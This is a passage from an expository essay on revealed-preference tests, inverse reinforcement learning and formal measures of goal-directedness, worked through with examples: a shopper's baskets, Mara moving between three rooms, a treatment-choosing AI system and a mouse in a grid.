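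On the usual reading, this shopper wastes 20 per cent of the budget. A trader could collect that money by buying the basket the shopper rejects on each trip for 8 and selling it for 10 on the other trip, when the shopper chooses it. The trader would make 4 on sales of 20. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends this reading and also mentions a psychological one, on which people can't tell similar baskets apart. The two readings suggest different explanations for a shortfall, and we can't tell from the index alone which is right.

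The index also has a technical flaw. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that it can equal 1 for someone who fails the axiom, if a rejected basket cost exactly as much as the one bought. This would have happened if the first shopper had bought (4, 3) on the second trip with a budget of 11. Drawing prices at random avoids this problem by making exact ties vanishingly unlikely.

### Would a random shopper pass?

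Suppose that someone spends the full 10 on each trip but picks a point on each budget line at random. The two lines cross at 3⅓ kilograms of each food. A first-trip basket would have been strictly cheaper on the second trip only if it contains less than 3⅓ kilograms of rice. Since the amount of rice can be anything from 0 to 10, that is a third of the line. A second-trip basket has the same one-in-three chance of having been strictly cheaper on the first trip. A contradiction requires both, so it occurs with probability

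⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9

Eight out of nine random shoppers pass, so passing is very weak evidence that someone maximizes utility. Random shoppers also average about 0.98 on the efficiency index for these two trips, so an average of 0.98 among real people would be no better than chance. Failing is more informative, because only 4 per cent of random shoppers score 0.8 or less.

Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987 that economists report the probability that a random chooser fails the test. This probability is known as Bronars's power, and here it is 1/9, or 11 per cent. More trips usually raise it, but only if the budget lines cross. If the shopper had 30 to spend on the second trip, every first-trip basket would be affordable then, and no basket that used up the 30 would have been affordable on the first trip. No choices could contradict each other, so the power would be zero.

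The figure also depends on what "random" means, as did the result when Młynarski and colleagues tested nerve cells for optimization. Crawford and De Rock describe an alternative that draws random choices from those people actually made, instead of treating every point on the line as equally likely. This comparison is more realistic, but its result depends on who those people were.

The game theorist Reinhard Selten suggested combining the pass rate with the difficulty of the test:

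predictive success = r − a

where r is the share of real people who pass and a is the share of all possible choices that would pass. It is 1 if everyone passes a test that almost no possible choices would pass, and −1 if everyone fails a test that almost all possible choices would pass. If 95 per cent of shoppers passed the two-trip test, predictive success would be only 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06. A harder test that 60 per cent of people and 10 per cent of possible choices passed would give 0.50, despite the lower pass rate.

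Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, brought this measure to revealed preference because a high pass rate might be a triumph for economic theory or a sign that "almost anything goes". They applied it to a large panel survey of Spanish consumers and found that it could radically change how well the theory appeared to perform. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, go further by reversing the burden of proof. Their statistical test starts from the hypothesis that a consumer chooses at random. They conclude that the consumer approximately maximizes utility only if the purchases are too consistent for random choice to be plausible.

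Grocery records are an undemanding test of maximization because they cover so many goods. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) prove that if the number of shopping trips is fixed and relative prices vary enough, the share of possible choices that pass the test approaches 100 per cent exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. In simulations with prices about as varied as those in American scanner data, over 90 per cent of random choosers pass with 10 trips and 9 goods, and about 95 per cent pass with 50 trips and 20 goods.

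Every contradiction includes at least one basket that the shopper could also have afforded on another trip, when prices were on average higher relative to the budget. Such a basket must consist mainly of goods that were cheap on that other trip. A random basket of many goods nearly always spreads the spending too evenly for that, so random choices among many goods rarely produce contradictions.

A more specific claim about the objective makes the test harder to pass. With 24 goods and 10 trips, more than 99.9 per cent of possible choices fit some utility function. At most about 7 per cent fit if the utility function must also divide the goods into six groups of four, with preferences within each group that don't depend on what the shopper buys from the other groups. But a shopper who fails this version may still maximize a utility function that doesn't divide the goods this way.

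### Twenty-five choices by 1,182 people

An experimenter can choose budget lines that cross often. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, did so with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person divided points online between a blue and a red account 25 times. One budget line might offer 80 blue points, 40 red points, or any mixture along the line between them. The computer drew a new line at random for each round. After each round it selected one account, with equal chances, but didn't reveal which. At the end it picked one round at random and paid a quarter of a euro for each point in the account selected in that round. A person could favour the cheaper account, accepting more risk for a higher expected payment, or avoid all risk by putting equal numbers of points in both.

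Choi and colleagues compared the participants with 25,000 simulated people who chose at random.

| | Participants | Random choosers |
|---|---|---|
| Average efficiency index | 0.881 | 0.659 |
| Share with an index above 0.925 | More than half | About 5% |
| Share with no contradictions | 22.8% | 0% |

All the random choosers contradicted themselves, so Bronars's power was 1. If only perfect consistency counts as passing, predictive success is about 0.23. The average index is a better measure of partial optimization, and it puts participants about 65 per cent of the way from chance to perfect consistency. On average, removing two or three of a person's 25 choices eliminated all of that person's contradictions.

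Choi and colleagues also simulated people who maximize a particular utility function but make mistakes, with mistakes that lose more utility being less likely. The probability of each choice is proportional to exp(γU), where U is the choice's utility, as in the formula that Młynarski and colleagues used for partly optimized nerve cells. Varying γ gives comparisons that range from pure chance to perfect maximization.

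Among households with similar incomes, education and other characteristics, those whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher on the index had, on average, 15 to 19 per cent more wealth. Choi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the index reflects a general ability to make decisions. The association changed little when they added controls such as past income, but it can't show that greater consistency would make a household richer.

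### Consistent with which objective?

A participant who put every point into the blue account in all 25 rounds would have a perfect score, because those choices maximize the number of blue points. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay, so whenever blue points were more expensive, this person would have given up an equal chance of a larger payment from the red account. Only 2.5 per cent of participants almost always chose the same end of the line, but many others sometimes put fewer points into the cheaper account.

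To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues added the mirror image of every choice to the data, swapping blue and red in both the prices and the points. Someone who doesn't care about the colour of an account should remain consistent, but the average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733. The first shopper's two trips are also mirror images, and both times the shopper bought more of whichever food was more expensive. With the two accounts this is clearly a mistake, but somebody might reasonably prefer rice to beans. The stricter test therefore requires an assumption about what people want, which Afriat's theorem does not need.

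Even a perfect score usually leaves many objectives possible. The second shopper's purchases maximize the function constructed earlier, but they also maximize

−x^(−1.41) − y^(−1.41)

Suppose that on a third trip rice costs 1, beans cost 4 and the budget is again 10. The first function predicts a basket of 10 kilograms of rice and no beans, while the other predicts about 3.1 kilograms of rice and 1.7 of beans. The earlier purchases can't settle which is right. Both earlier baskets now cost more than 10, so whatever the shopper buys on the third trip will be consistent with them. Crawford and De Rock explain that additional purchases at varied prices narrow the range of utility functions that fit. Andrews, who proposes such consistency tests for AI systems, likewise stresses that passing them does not restrict which objective a system pursues. (Attempts to recover a particular reward from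 a person's actions run into the same difficulty.)

Failing the test doesn't show that someone lacks an objective either. A shopper who buys mostly soup in January and mostly ice cream in July might violate the axiom while maximizing a utility function that includes the weather. Choi and colleagues note that any unrecorded influence can have this effect if it changes between choices. An economist can test the explanation by comparing purchases made in similar weather. But if the economist may add whatever influence removes the violation, the claim that the shopper maximizes something is as empty as the one about the stone.

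Consistency also doesn't show how a person arrives at a choice. Choi and colleagues point out that people may cope with a complicated problem by following a simple rule, and that their choices can then be consistent without reflecting their underlying preferences. For example, a shopper might always spend half the money on rice and half on beans. At any prices, this rule leads to the affordable basket with the largest value of x times y. At the first trip's prices, that basket is 5 kilograms of rice and 2.5 of beans. A shopper who calculated x times y for every affordable basket and chose the largest would make the same purchases, so no one could tell the two shoppers apart from their purchases, however long the record.

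## A person performing a task: recovering rewards by inverse reinforcement learning

A shopper's purchases on one trip hardly limit what they can buy on the next, but in many other tasks each step determines what a person can do afterwards, and some steps are worth taking only for what comes later. To work out what the person wants, an observer then has to consider whole sequences of actions.

Suppose Mara is at home in a row of three rooms: a study, a hall and a kitchen. The room she is in is the *state*. Every minute she takes one of two *actions*, left or right. Going left in the study or right in the kitchen leaves her where she is. Her *policy* specifies which action she takes in each room. Her *reward function* gives each step a number, which here depends only on the room where the step ends: 0.8 for the study, 0 for the hall and 1 for the kitchen. Each minute of delay halves how much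 a reward counts, so her *discount factor* γ is 0.5.

Staying in the kitchen is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and staying in the study is worth 1.6. If Mara starts in the study, walking to the kitchen earns nothing in the first minute and is worth 1 in total, so she stays in the study. If she starts in the hall, she goes to the kitchen and stays there.

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. *Inverse* reinforcement learning starts from the policy and looks for the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. Write Q(s, a) for the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the observed policy π from then on. The policy is optimal exactly when

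Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and action a

If we set the hall's reward to 0, Mara's policy passes this test when

½ r(kitchen) ≤ r(study) ≤ r(kitchen)

Her true rewards satisfy this condition, but so would any reward between 0.5 and 1 for the study. Giving every room a reward of 0 also satisfies it. This trivial solution fits any policy, because every policy then earns a total reward of 0.

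Ng and Russell suggested a rule for choosing among the candidate rewards. Amin and Singh (2016) describe it as a heuristic in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The rule prefers rewards for which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin, and it penalizes rewards for being far from zero. If no reward may exceed 1 and the penalty is small, the rule gives the kitchen 1 and the study 0.5, which understates how much Mara likes the study.

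### Changing the surroundings

Some ambiguity in Mara's rewards is harmless. Doubling all of them, or adding 3 to each, would change none of her decisions in any house, so Amin and Singh set the worst state's reward to 0 and the best state's to 1. The ambiguity in the study's value does matter, because values of 0.6 and 0.9 lead to the same behaviour in this house but would lead to different behaviour in some others.

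An experimenter who can rearrange the house at will can find the study's reward. Suppose Mara can no longer leave the kitchen or the hall once she is there, and the study door takes her to the kitchen with probability p and to the hall otherwise. She will stay in the study if its reward is greater than p. If she stays when p is 0.75 but goes through the door when p is 0.875 or 0.8125, the reward must be between 0.75 and 0.8125, and each further test halves this range.

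With more states, the experimenter first uses a knockout tournament to find the best and worst states, then runs these lotteries in all the other states at once. Amin and Singh prove that the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error. With this method, 27 experiments are enough for 1,000 states and an error of 0.01.

They acknowledge that few experimenters have such power, and also consider one who can only build walls in a maze. An agent that always takes the shortest path to a square x might also value a square y that lies on the way. If new walls put x at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y, then y must have some value of its own. In simulations on grids of 100 squares, where the best square was worth 10, every attempt to infer the rewards from a single maze had an error of more than 5. These methods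 assume that the agent understands every new maze and acts optimally in it.

### Mistakes as evidence

People don't act optimally. If Mara stays in the kitchen most of the time but sometimes wanders out for no reason, the only rewards that make all her actions optimal are those that value every room equally. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, 2008) addresses this problem for noisy, imperfect data on how people drive and find their way. It uses maximum entropy inference, the method Jaynes applied to dice, to assign a probability to every sequence of decisions.

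A common version of this idea is the *Boltzmann-rational* model, in which a person takes action a in state s with probability

P(a | s) ∝ exp(βQ*(s, a))

Here Q* is the value of taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards. The constant β sets how reliably the person picks the better action, as it did for partly optimized nerve cells. A closely related model, maximum *causal* entropy, adds a reward bonus for acting unpredictably. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation at the time.

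| Room | Better action | Advantage in Q* | Taken if β = 0 | Taken if β = 2 | Taken if β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Stay | 0.6 | 50% | 77% | 99.8% |
| Hall | Go to the kitchen | 0.4 | 50% | 69% | 98.2% |
| Kitchen | Stay | 1.0 | 50% | 88% | over 99.9% |

If the model is right, an observer can learn more about Mara's rewards from her mistakes than from perfect behaviour. The logarithm of the odds that she takes the better action is β times its advantage, so the observer can infer her rewards from how often she takes each action, without changing the house. When β is 2, these logarithms are 1.2 in the study and 2 in the kitchen. The advantage of staying in the study is 2r(study) − r(kitchen), and that of staying in the kitchen is r(kitchen). The ratio of the first advantage to the second is 1.2/2 = 0.6, so the study is worth 0.8 times as much as the kitchen.

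Economists derived the same formula from different assumptions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that a standard econometric model of repeated choices makes the same predictions as the maximum entropy model. In the econometric model, people have passing tastes that the observer can't see, such as a sudden wish for fresh air, and they always choose what is best given those tastes. An observer therefore can't tell from Mara's record whether she leaves the kitchen by mistake or for a good private reason.

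The reward may also depend on where a step begins as well as where it ends, and this introduces an ambiguity called *potential shaping*. Choose any function Φ of the state and replace the reward R for a step from s to s′ with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let Φ be 2 for the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. Entering the kitchen now earns 2 instead of 1, staying there earns 0, and leaving costs 2. Originally, Mara enjoyed every minute in the kitchen. Now she enjoys arriving, dreads leaving and feels nothing in between. But her behaviour is the same, mistakes included, because the added terms change the value of both actions in a room by the same amount. Changing the floor plan doesn't help either. (Amin and Singh avoid the problem by letting the reward depend on the state alone.)

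By Kang's theorem, shaping is the only ambiguity left in the maximum entropy model if the surroundings, the discount factor and the amount of noise are known. Econometricians remove this ambiguity by assuming that they already know the reward for one action in every state. For example, a well-known study of when to replace bus engines treated the cost of a new engine as part of the model instead of inferring it from the data.

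### Any reward fits some planner

Boltzmann-rational people make random mistakes, but many human errors are systematic. Suppose Mara looks only one minute ahead and stays put unless a better room is next door. If she cares only about the kitchen, she will still stay in the study, because the hall next door is no better. Her policy matches that of a far-sighted person who likes both the kitchen and the study, so an observer who assumes she is far-sighted will wrongly conclude that she likes the study.

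Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give this problem a general form. A *planner* p is a function that turns a reward R into a policy p(R). It contains all of a person's foresight, false beliefs, biases and errors. A planner and a reward are compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Their theorem has two parts:

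- for every policy π and every reward R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π;
- for every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, some reward R satisfies p(R) = π.

To prove the first part, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward it receives. The second part holds by definition, since a planner can produce π only if it does so for some reward. So behaviour alone places no restriction on the reward. Watching Mara for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every state.

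Three pairs fit any policy in a particularly unhelpful way. For Mara they are as follows.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Indifferent: stay in the study, leave the hall for the kitchen and stay in the kitchen, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Greedy: take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action Mara takes in each room, 0 for the other |
| Anti-greedy: take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action Mara takes in each room, 0 for the other |

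On these accounts, Mara wants nothing, wants to do exactly what she does, or wants to do anything other than what she does but always fails. The greedy pair uses the same construction that made the stone in the field a perfect maximizer.

The theorem matters to anyone who wants to help Mara, including designers of AI systems that are supposed to learn what people want by watching them. A helper who doesn't know her reward can't choose a safe compromise. If R is the reward with the largest gap, D, between the best and worst possible results, then a plan that falls short of the best result for R by x falls short of the best result for −R by D − x. One of these shortfalls must be at least D/2. Since both rewards fit Mara's behaviour with some planner, the helper can't rule out a loss of at least half the worst possible loss.

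### Why simplicity doesn't help

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists routinely prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them both. Adding one instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns this program into one that produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three pairs in the table each consist of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

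Choosing the most compact description does not single out the true pair. A far-sighted planner and a short list of rewards could generate everything Mara would do in a house with a thousand rooms, and together they are much shorter than a list of a thousand actions. But a short program for her policy can use the same planner and the same list, and the indifferent planner can run that program regardless of the reward it receives. This second description is just as compact, but it treats Mara's liking for the kitchen as part of how she plans and implies that she wants nothing.

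A believable account of a person is probably longer than the three pairs, because it has to say exactly how the person makes mistakes. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would have to include such details. It would also contain choices that the policy doesn't determine, since people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of their argument as a conjecture.

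Simplicity also can't tell a reward from its opposite. For any planner p, define the inverted planner −p by

−p(R) = p(−R)

Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward R as p would respond to −R. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), the original policy. If a far-sighted planner and a reward of 1 for the kitchen explain what Mara does, then a planner that always does what is worst for her and a reward of −1 for the kitchen explain it equally well, with only two extra minus signs.

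Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the indifferent planner, and limiting only the planner's complexity allows the other two pairs. Counting the program's running time makes little difference. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex still allows a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in others. It also doesn't rule out the inverted pair, whose two parts are as complex as the originals.

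### Replies to the theorem

The most common reply is to assume something about the planner. Assuming that Mara doesn't systematically act against her own interests, for example, rules out the inverted pair. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this reply and call such assumptions *normative*, because they concern what counts as acting reasonably and no observation of behaviour can establish them. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share many of these assumptions. Recovering Mara's rewards may therefore still be possible, but the theorem shows that it requires such assumptions as well as data about her behaviour.

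Researchers have tried to make the assumptions more realistic. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) surveys planners that avoid risk or discount the future unevenly, as psychologists have found people do. It also describes work by Shah and colleagues, who tried to learn the planner from data before inferring the reward and met significant practical difficulties.

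Evidence other than behaviour can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and he can beat her only if he holds the last two tens, but he has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm him by losing and have judged from his manner that he has the tens. Her call fits both rewards, even though they are exact opposites. Someone who could look inside Alice's head and see whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner could tell which reward she has. But they would need further evidence to know which internal process stands for the cards and which for Bob.

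A third reply is that a program's simplicity depends on the language it is written in. In a language that had a single symbol for the true planner and reward, the true pair would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's result therefore covers only languages in which a few basic operations, such as negating a reward, take little space, as they do in most programming languages. A language with short words for ordinary human motives and weaknesses might well favour sensible explanations, but whoever designed it would have built in the normative assumptions by choosing its vocabulary.

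### A slightly wrong planner

If an observer has to assume a planner, some errors in that assumption are harmless, as Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. For example, an observer who assumes the wrong β for a Boltzmann-rational person still ranks every policy correctly, because the error only rescales the reward.

An error in the discount factor can be disastrous. Suppose the observer believes that Mara's is 0.5, and uses shaping with Φ equal to 20 for the kitchen. The shaped reward gives 11 for entering the kitchen, −9 for each further minute there and −20 for leaving. With a discount factor of 0.5 it is equivalent to her true reward, so the observer may settle on either. But suppose her discount factor is really 0.6. Her policy is the same as before, so nothing in it would alert the observer. The shaped reward,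 however, is now equivalent to one that gives the kitchen

1 − (0.6 − 0.5) × 20 = −1

A helper who maximized this reward on Mara's behalf would keep her out of the kitchen. If the true discount factor were 0.501, setting Φ to 2,000 would have the same effect. Skalse and Abate prove that no error in the discount factor is small enough to be safe. They prove this for optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy planners, and the same is true of errors about where each action leads.

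Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred rewards. If all of Mara's rewards were a hundred times smaller and β were still 2, she would stay in the kitchen 50.5 per cent of the time, compared with 49.6 per cent if those rewards were reversed. An observer who misjudged this frequency by one percentage point could conclude that she dislikes the kitchen.

These theorems show what can go wrong in the worst case, but not how often it does. An observer who allowed only rewards that depend on the room reached would never consider the strange reward with Φ equal to 20. Skalse and Abate agree that such restrictions may help, but point out that the true reward must be among those allowed. Experiments also provide some encouraging evidence. In their longer paper, they report that Chan and colleagues found large errors when the assumed planner was wrong, but smaller ones as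 it became more accurate.

### Learning from people who fall short

One recent method avoids specifying a planner in detail. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use several people, none of whom needs to perform the task optimally. For each person k, the observer declares a limit εₖ on how far that person falls short, and keeps only the rewards for which

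best attainable score − score of person k ≤ εₖ

Rewards that meet this condition for every person remain candidates. Adding a person can rule out candidates but never add new ones. If the declared limits are correct, the true reward always remains a candidate.

The method can combine partial knowledge from different people. In one simulation, travellers crossed a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals to other squares, and each traveller knew how to use only one. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly best policy fell short according to the recovered reward, so a perfect result would be 0. As the number of travellers rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum entropy method it hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. That method pools all the journeys and tends to give high rewards to whatever people do most often, so when 19 of the 20 travellers ignore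 a portal, it rewards ignoring it.

The constant reward also satisfies every condition, since every policy is optimal under it. Kim and colleagues exclude it by choosing the reward that most clearly separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be poor, such as acting at random. They also need the limits εₖ, which are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. If the observer declares a very bad traveller nearly optimal, the set excludes the true reward. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and gradually tightening them while checking the results.

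### The same goal in new circumstances

Even someone who knows exactly what an agent wants may be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation, because its behaviour also depends on what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) illustrates this with an AI system that chooses between two treatments. The system wants patients to be healthy, and it has learned correctly how often each treatment works. It has also seen each patient's blood pressure, which is at one of two levels.

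| Share of patients | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Level A, healthy | 20% | 40% |
| Level A, ill | 20% | 0% |
| Level B, healthy | 20% | 20% |
| Level B, ill | 40% | 40% |

Treatment 1 makes 60 per cent of patients healthy and treatment 0 only 40 per cent, so the system prescribes treatment 1. Now suppose that all the patients start taking a second drug that puts their blood pressure at level A. We can't tell from the data which treatment would then be better. Treatment 1 has worked for everyone at level A, but the 60 per cent of patients who used to be at level B may differ in other ways, and we don't know how they would respond at level A. Anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent of all patients could be healthy with treatment 1, and from 20 to 80 per cent with treatment 0.

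The advantage of treatment 1 could therefore be anything from −40 to +80 percentage points. The system may have learned a model of the world in which treatment 1 is better or one in which treatment 0 is better. Both models fit everything it has seen and done, so no observer can tell from its past prescriptions which treatment it will choose.

Behaviour is more informative when the new situation resembles the old one. Suppose that 90 per cent of patients had been at level A with either treatment, and that 80 per cent of all patients given treatment 1 had been both at level A and healthy, compared with 20 per cent of those given treatment 0. The ranges would then be 80 to 90 per cent for treatment 1 and 20 to 30 per cent for treatment 0, so an observer could be sure that the system would not choose treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition for ruling out an action in this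 way, and show that observing the system in more environments narrows the ranges. An observer who knows that something about blood pressure will change, but not what, cannot rule out any action.

All of this assumes that the system chooses the action it considers best and that the observer knows its goal. If the system ignores small differences in value, an action has to be worse by a larger margin before an observer can exclude it. The system may also have learned to pursue a substitute for health, such as its own idea of how a disease progresses. Suppose the substitute counts healthy patients as healthy at least 90 per cent of the time. The lowest possible advantage of treatment 1, as the system sees it, can then drop from −40 to −64 percentage points. If the observer knows nothing about how the substitute relates to health, the advantage could be as low as −100, and past behaviour gives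 no guidance.

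## A rock, a thermostat and a mouse in a grid: formal tests for goal-directedness

Anyone who infers Mara's rewards from her behaviour assumes that she has some. Philosophers and computer scientists have looked for ways to test that assumption, to distinguish systems that pursue goals from systems that merely behave in some way. Three examples help to compare their proposals. A rock lies on a beach. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is colder than the temperature on its dial, and off when the room is warmer. A mouse stands in the middle of a row of squares, smells whether a piece of cheese is at the left or the right end, and walks one way or the other.

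### Recovery from a disturbance

Philosophers of science became interested in goals from the 1940s onwards because of thermostats and heat-seeking missiles. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) describes a group of them, including Arturo Rosenblueth, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, who wanted to say what a missile has in common with a falcon without using words such as "purpose". They settled on two properties. A system is *plastic* if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. A thermostat is both, because it warms the room from 10 degrees or from 15, and keeps the heating on for longer if someone opens a window. On this view a system's history doesn't matter, so a thermostat that came together by accident would be just as goal-directed.

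Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, gives a similar definition. An *optimizing system* tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and continues to do so after disturbances. One example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by minimizing (x² − 2)². It starts from a guess for x and repeatedly takes a small step downhill. If someone overwrites x during the run, the program continues from the new value and still finds the answer. Some first guesses fail, although Flint allows any number. With the step size in the example, a guess of −1 leads to −1.414, 0 stays at 0 because the slope there is zero, and 100 produces larger and larger numbers.

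The rock on the beach is not an optimizing system, since it only stays as it is, but a ball in a valley is one because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. Flint accepts that the ball counts and treats optimization as a matter of degree. A barrier on the slope stops the ball, but a robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over, so the ball and robot together are more robust than the ball alone.

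It is unclear how small the target set has to be. The definition would still seem to apply if the target left out just one of the starting configurations. We could instead measure how much smaller the target is. If a room can start anywhere between 5 and 25 degrees and ends within half a degree of 20, the target is a twentieth of the starting range. But this fraction depends on whether we count temperatures or arrangements of atoms. The two metal blocks that settled at 350 kelvin end in a tiny part of the range of temperatures they could have had. If we count arrangements of their atoms, though, nearly every arrangement with the same total energy has the blocks at almost equal temperatures, so the target is nearly the whole set. Flint relies on counting arrangements to argue that the universe, which tends towards maximum entropy, is at most an extremely weak optimizing system. If we count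 temperatures, any two objects that reach the same temperature optimize strongly.

Other optimizers don't approach the answer through successive estimates. For example, a program can minimize (x − 3)² by setting the slope, 2(x − 3), to zero and solving for x. Overwriting a number halfway through makes the answer wrong, because no later step corrects it. Solving the equation is still as good a way to optimize as moving downhill step by step.

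Systems that don't reach their goals are also a problem. Tugby discusses an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches at a mousehole and no mouse appears. The cat reaches no outcome, so nothing in its behaviour shows whether it is after a mouse or a bird. We could say that it would have caught a mouse if one had appeared, but that can be false even if the cat was waiting for a mouse. Its owner might have offered it salmon at that moment, and it would have lost interest in the mouse. Nobody can list every possible kind of interference in order to exclude it. If we instead exclude whatever would stop the cat, the claim becomes that it would catch the mouse unless something prevented it, which is true of anything. Tugby takes these difficulties as a reason to consider whether goal-directedness is a real property that doesn't reduce to facts about behaviour.

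### Moving the target

The thermostat and the ball in the valley both recover from disturbances, but only the thermostat's target is easy to change. Flint calls a system *retargetable* if a microscopic change turns it into an equally robust optimizing system with a different target. Turning the thermostat's dial from 20 to 17 hardly alters the device, but the room now settles at 17 and returns there after someone opens a window. Making the ball settle somewhere else would require reshaping the valley. Trees are an intermediate case, since giving a tree differently shaped leaves would mean changing the DNA in all its cells.

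The recovery at 17 degrees is essential to the test. Cutting the thermostat's wire would also change the room's temperature, but the temperature would then follow the weather.

Whether a system is retargetable can depend on where its boundary is drawn. Iron balls on a table with magnets underneath roll to wherever the magnets pull them. If the magnets are electromagnets with a control knob, the table, balls and magnets together are retargetable, but the balls alone aren't. So a retargetable system has a part that sets the destination, which may be as simple as a knob, and changing its setting makes the same machinery work towards a different destination.

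### Does a goal help to predict the behaviour?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a criterion based on prediction. An observer can predict what a system will do from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett called the third method the *intentional stance* and thought it justified when it is useful. Physics already predicts that the rock will stay where it is, so adding that it likes the spot doesn't improve the prediction. By assuming that a mouse wants the cheese, an observer can predict what it will do in many different mazes, and nobody could get the same predictions from its nerve cells.

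*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a calculation. It describes a *device* directly by which output follows each input, and an *agent* by the function it optimizes. It then uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each description given the system's behaviour.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese ten times out of ten. A device that turns at random would do this one time in 1,024. An agent that wants cheese but errs 10 per cent of the time would do it 35 per cent of the time, so the ten trials raise the odds of this agent against the random device by a factor of 357. But a device that walks towards the smell of cheese, with the same error rate, would also do it 35 per cent of the time. Only the probabilities that the observer gave the two descriptions beforehand can separate this device from the agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in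 *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, note that Orseau and colleagues used a standard prior, which favours goals that a short program can describe.

MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure of their own, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It compares how well a goal predicts the behaviour with how well pure chance does. In their example, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and its utility is 1 if the mouse gets it and −1 if it doesn't. For every average utility the mouse could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. When there is a single choice, these policies are Boltzmann-rational:

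P(towards the cheese) = exp(β)/(exp(β) + exp(−β))

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The formula gives 0.8 when exp(2β) = 4, so β = log 2, or about 0.69. A prediction scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did. On average, the two predictions score

with the goal: 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50

by chance: log 0.5 = −0.69

The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. If the mouse always went to the cheese, the goal would predict every move with certainty and score 0, so the difference would be 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

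| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting β | −∞ | −0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.47 | ∞ |
| Goal-directedness | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

These numbers measure the evidence that the behaviour is no accident, which is different from how often the mouse succeeds. The mouse that chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time is 60 per cent of the way from chance to perfect success, but it gets only 28 per cent of the maximum score. Ten typical choices by this mouse favour the goal over chance by a factor of about 7, compared with 1,024 for ten perfect choices.

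This is also why a mouse that never gets the cheese scores as high as one that always does. Avoiding the cheese every time requires responding to its location just as reliably as always getting it does, and a negative β predicts the avoiding mouse's moves perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues point out that anyone who dislikes this result can make the score negative for policies that do worse than chance.

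The measure would be trivial if the target could include the mouse's own actions, because any mouse with a fixed rule could then get the maximum score, just as the stone in the field did. Suppose a mouse always turns left, wherever the cheese is. It gets the cheese half the time, and its score for cheese is 0. But if utility is 1 for turning left and −1 for turning right, its score is 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues therefore measure goal-directedness towards variables other than the actions, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. This helps only if those variables don't just record the actions. The square where the mouse ends up shows which way it turned, so the left-turning mouse would still score 0.69 if its final position were the target.

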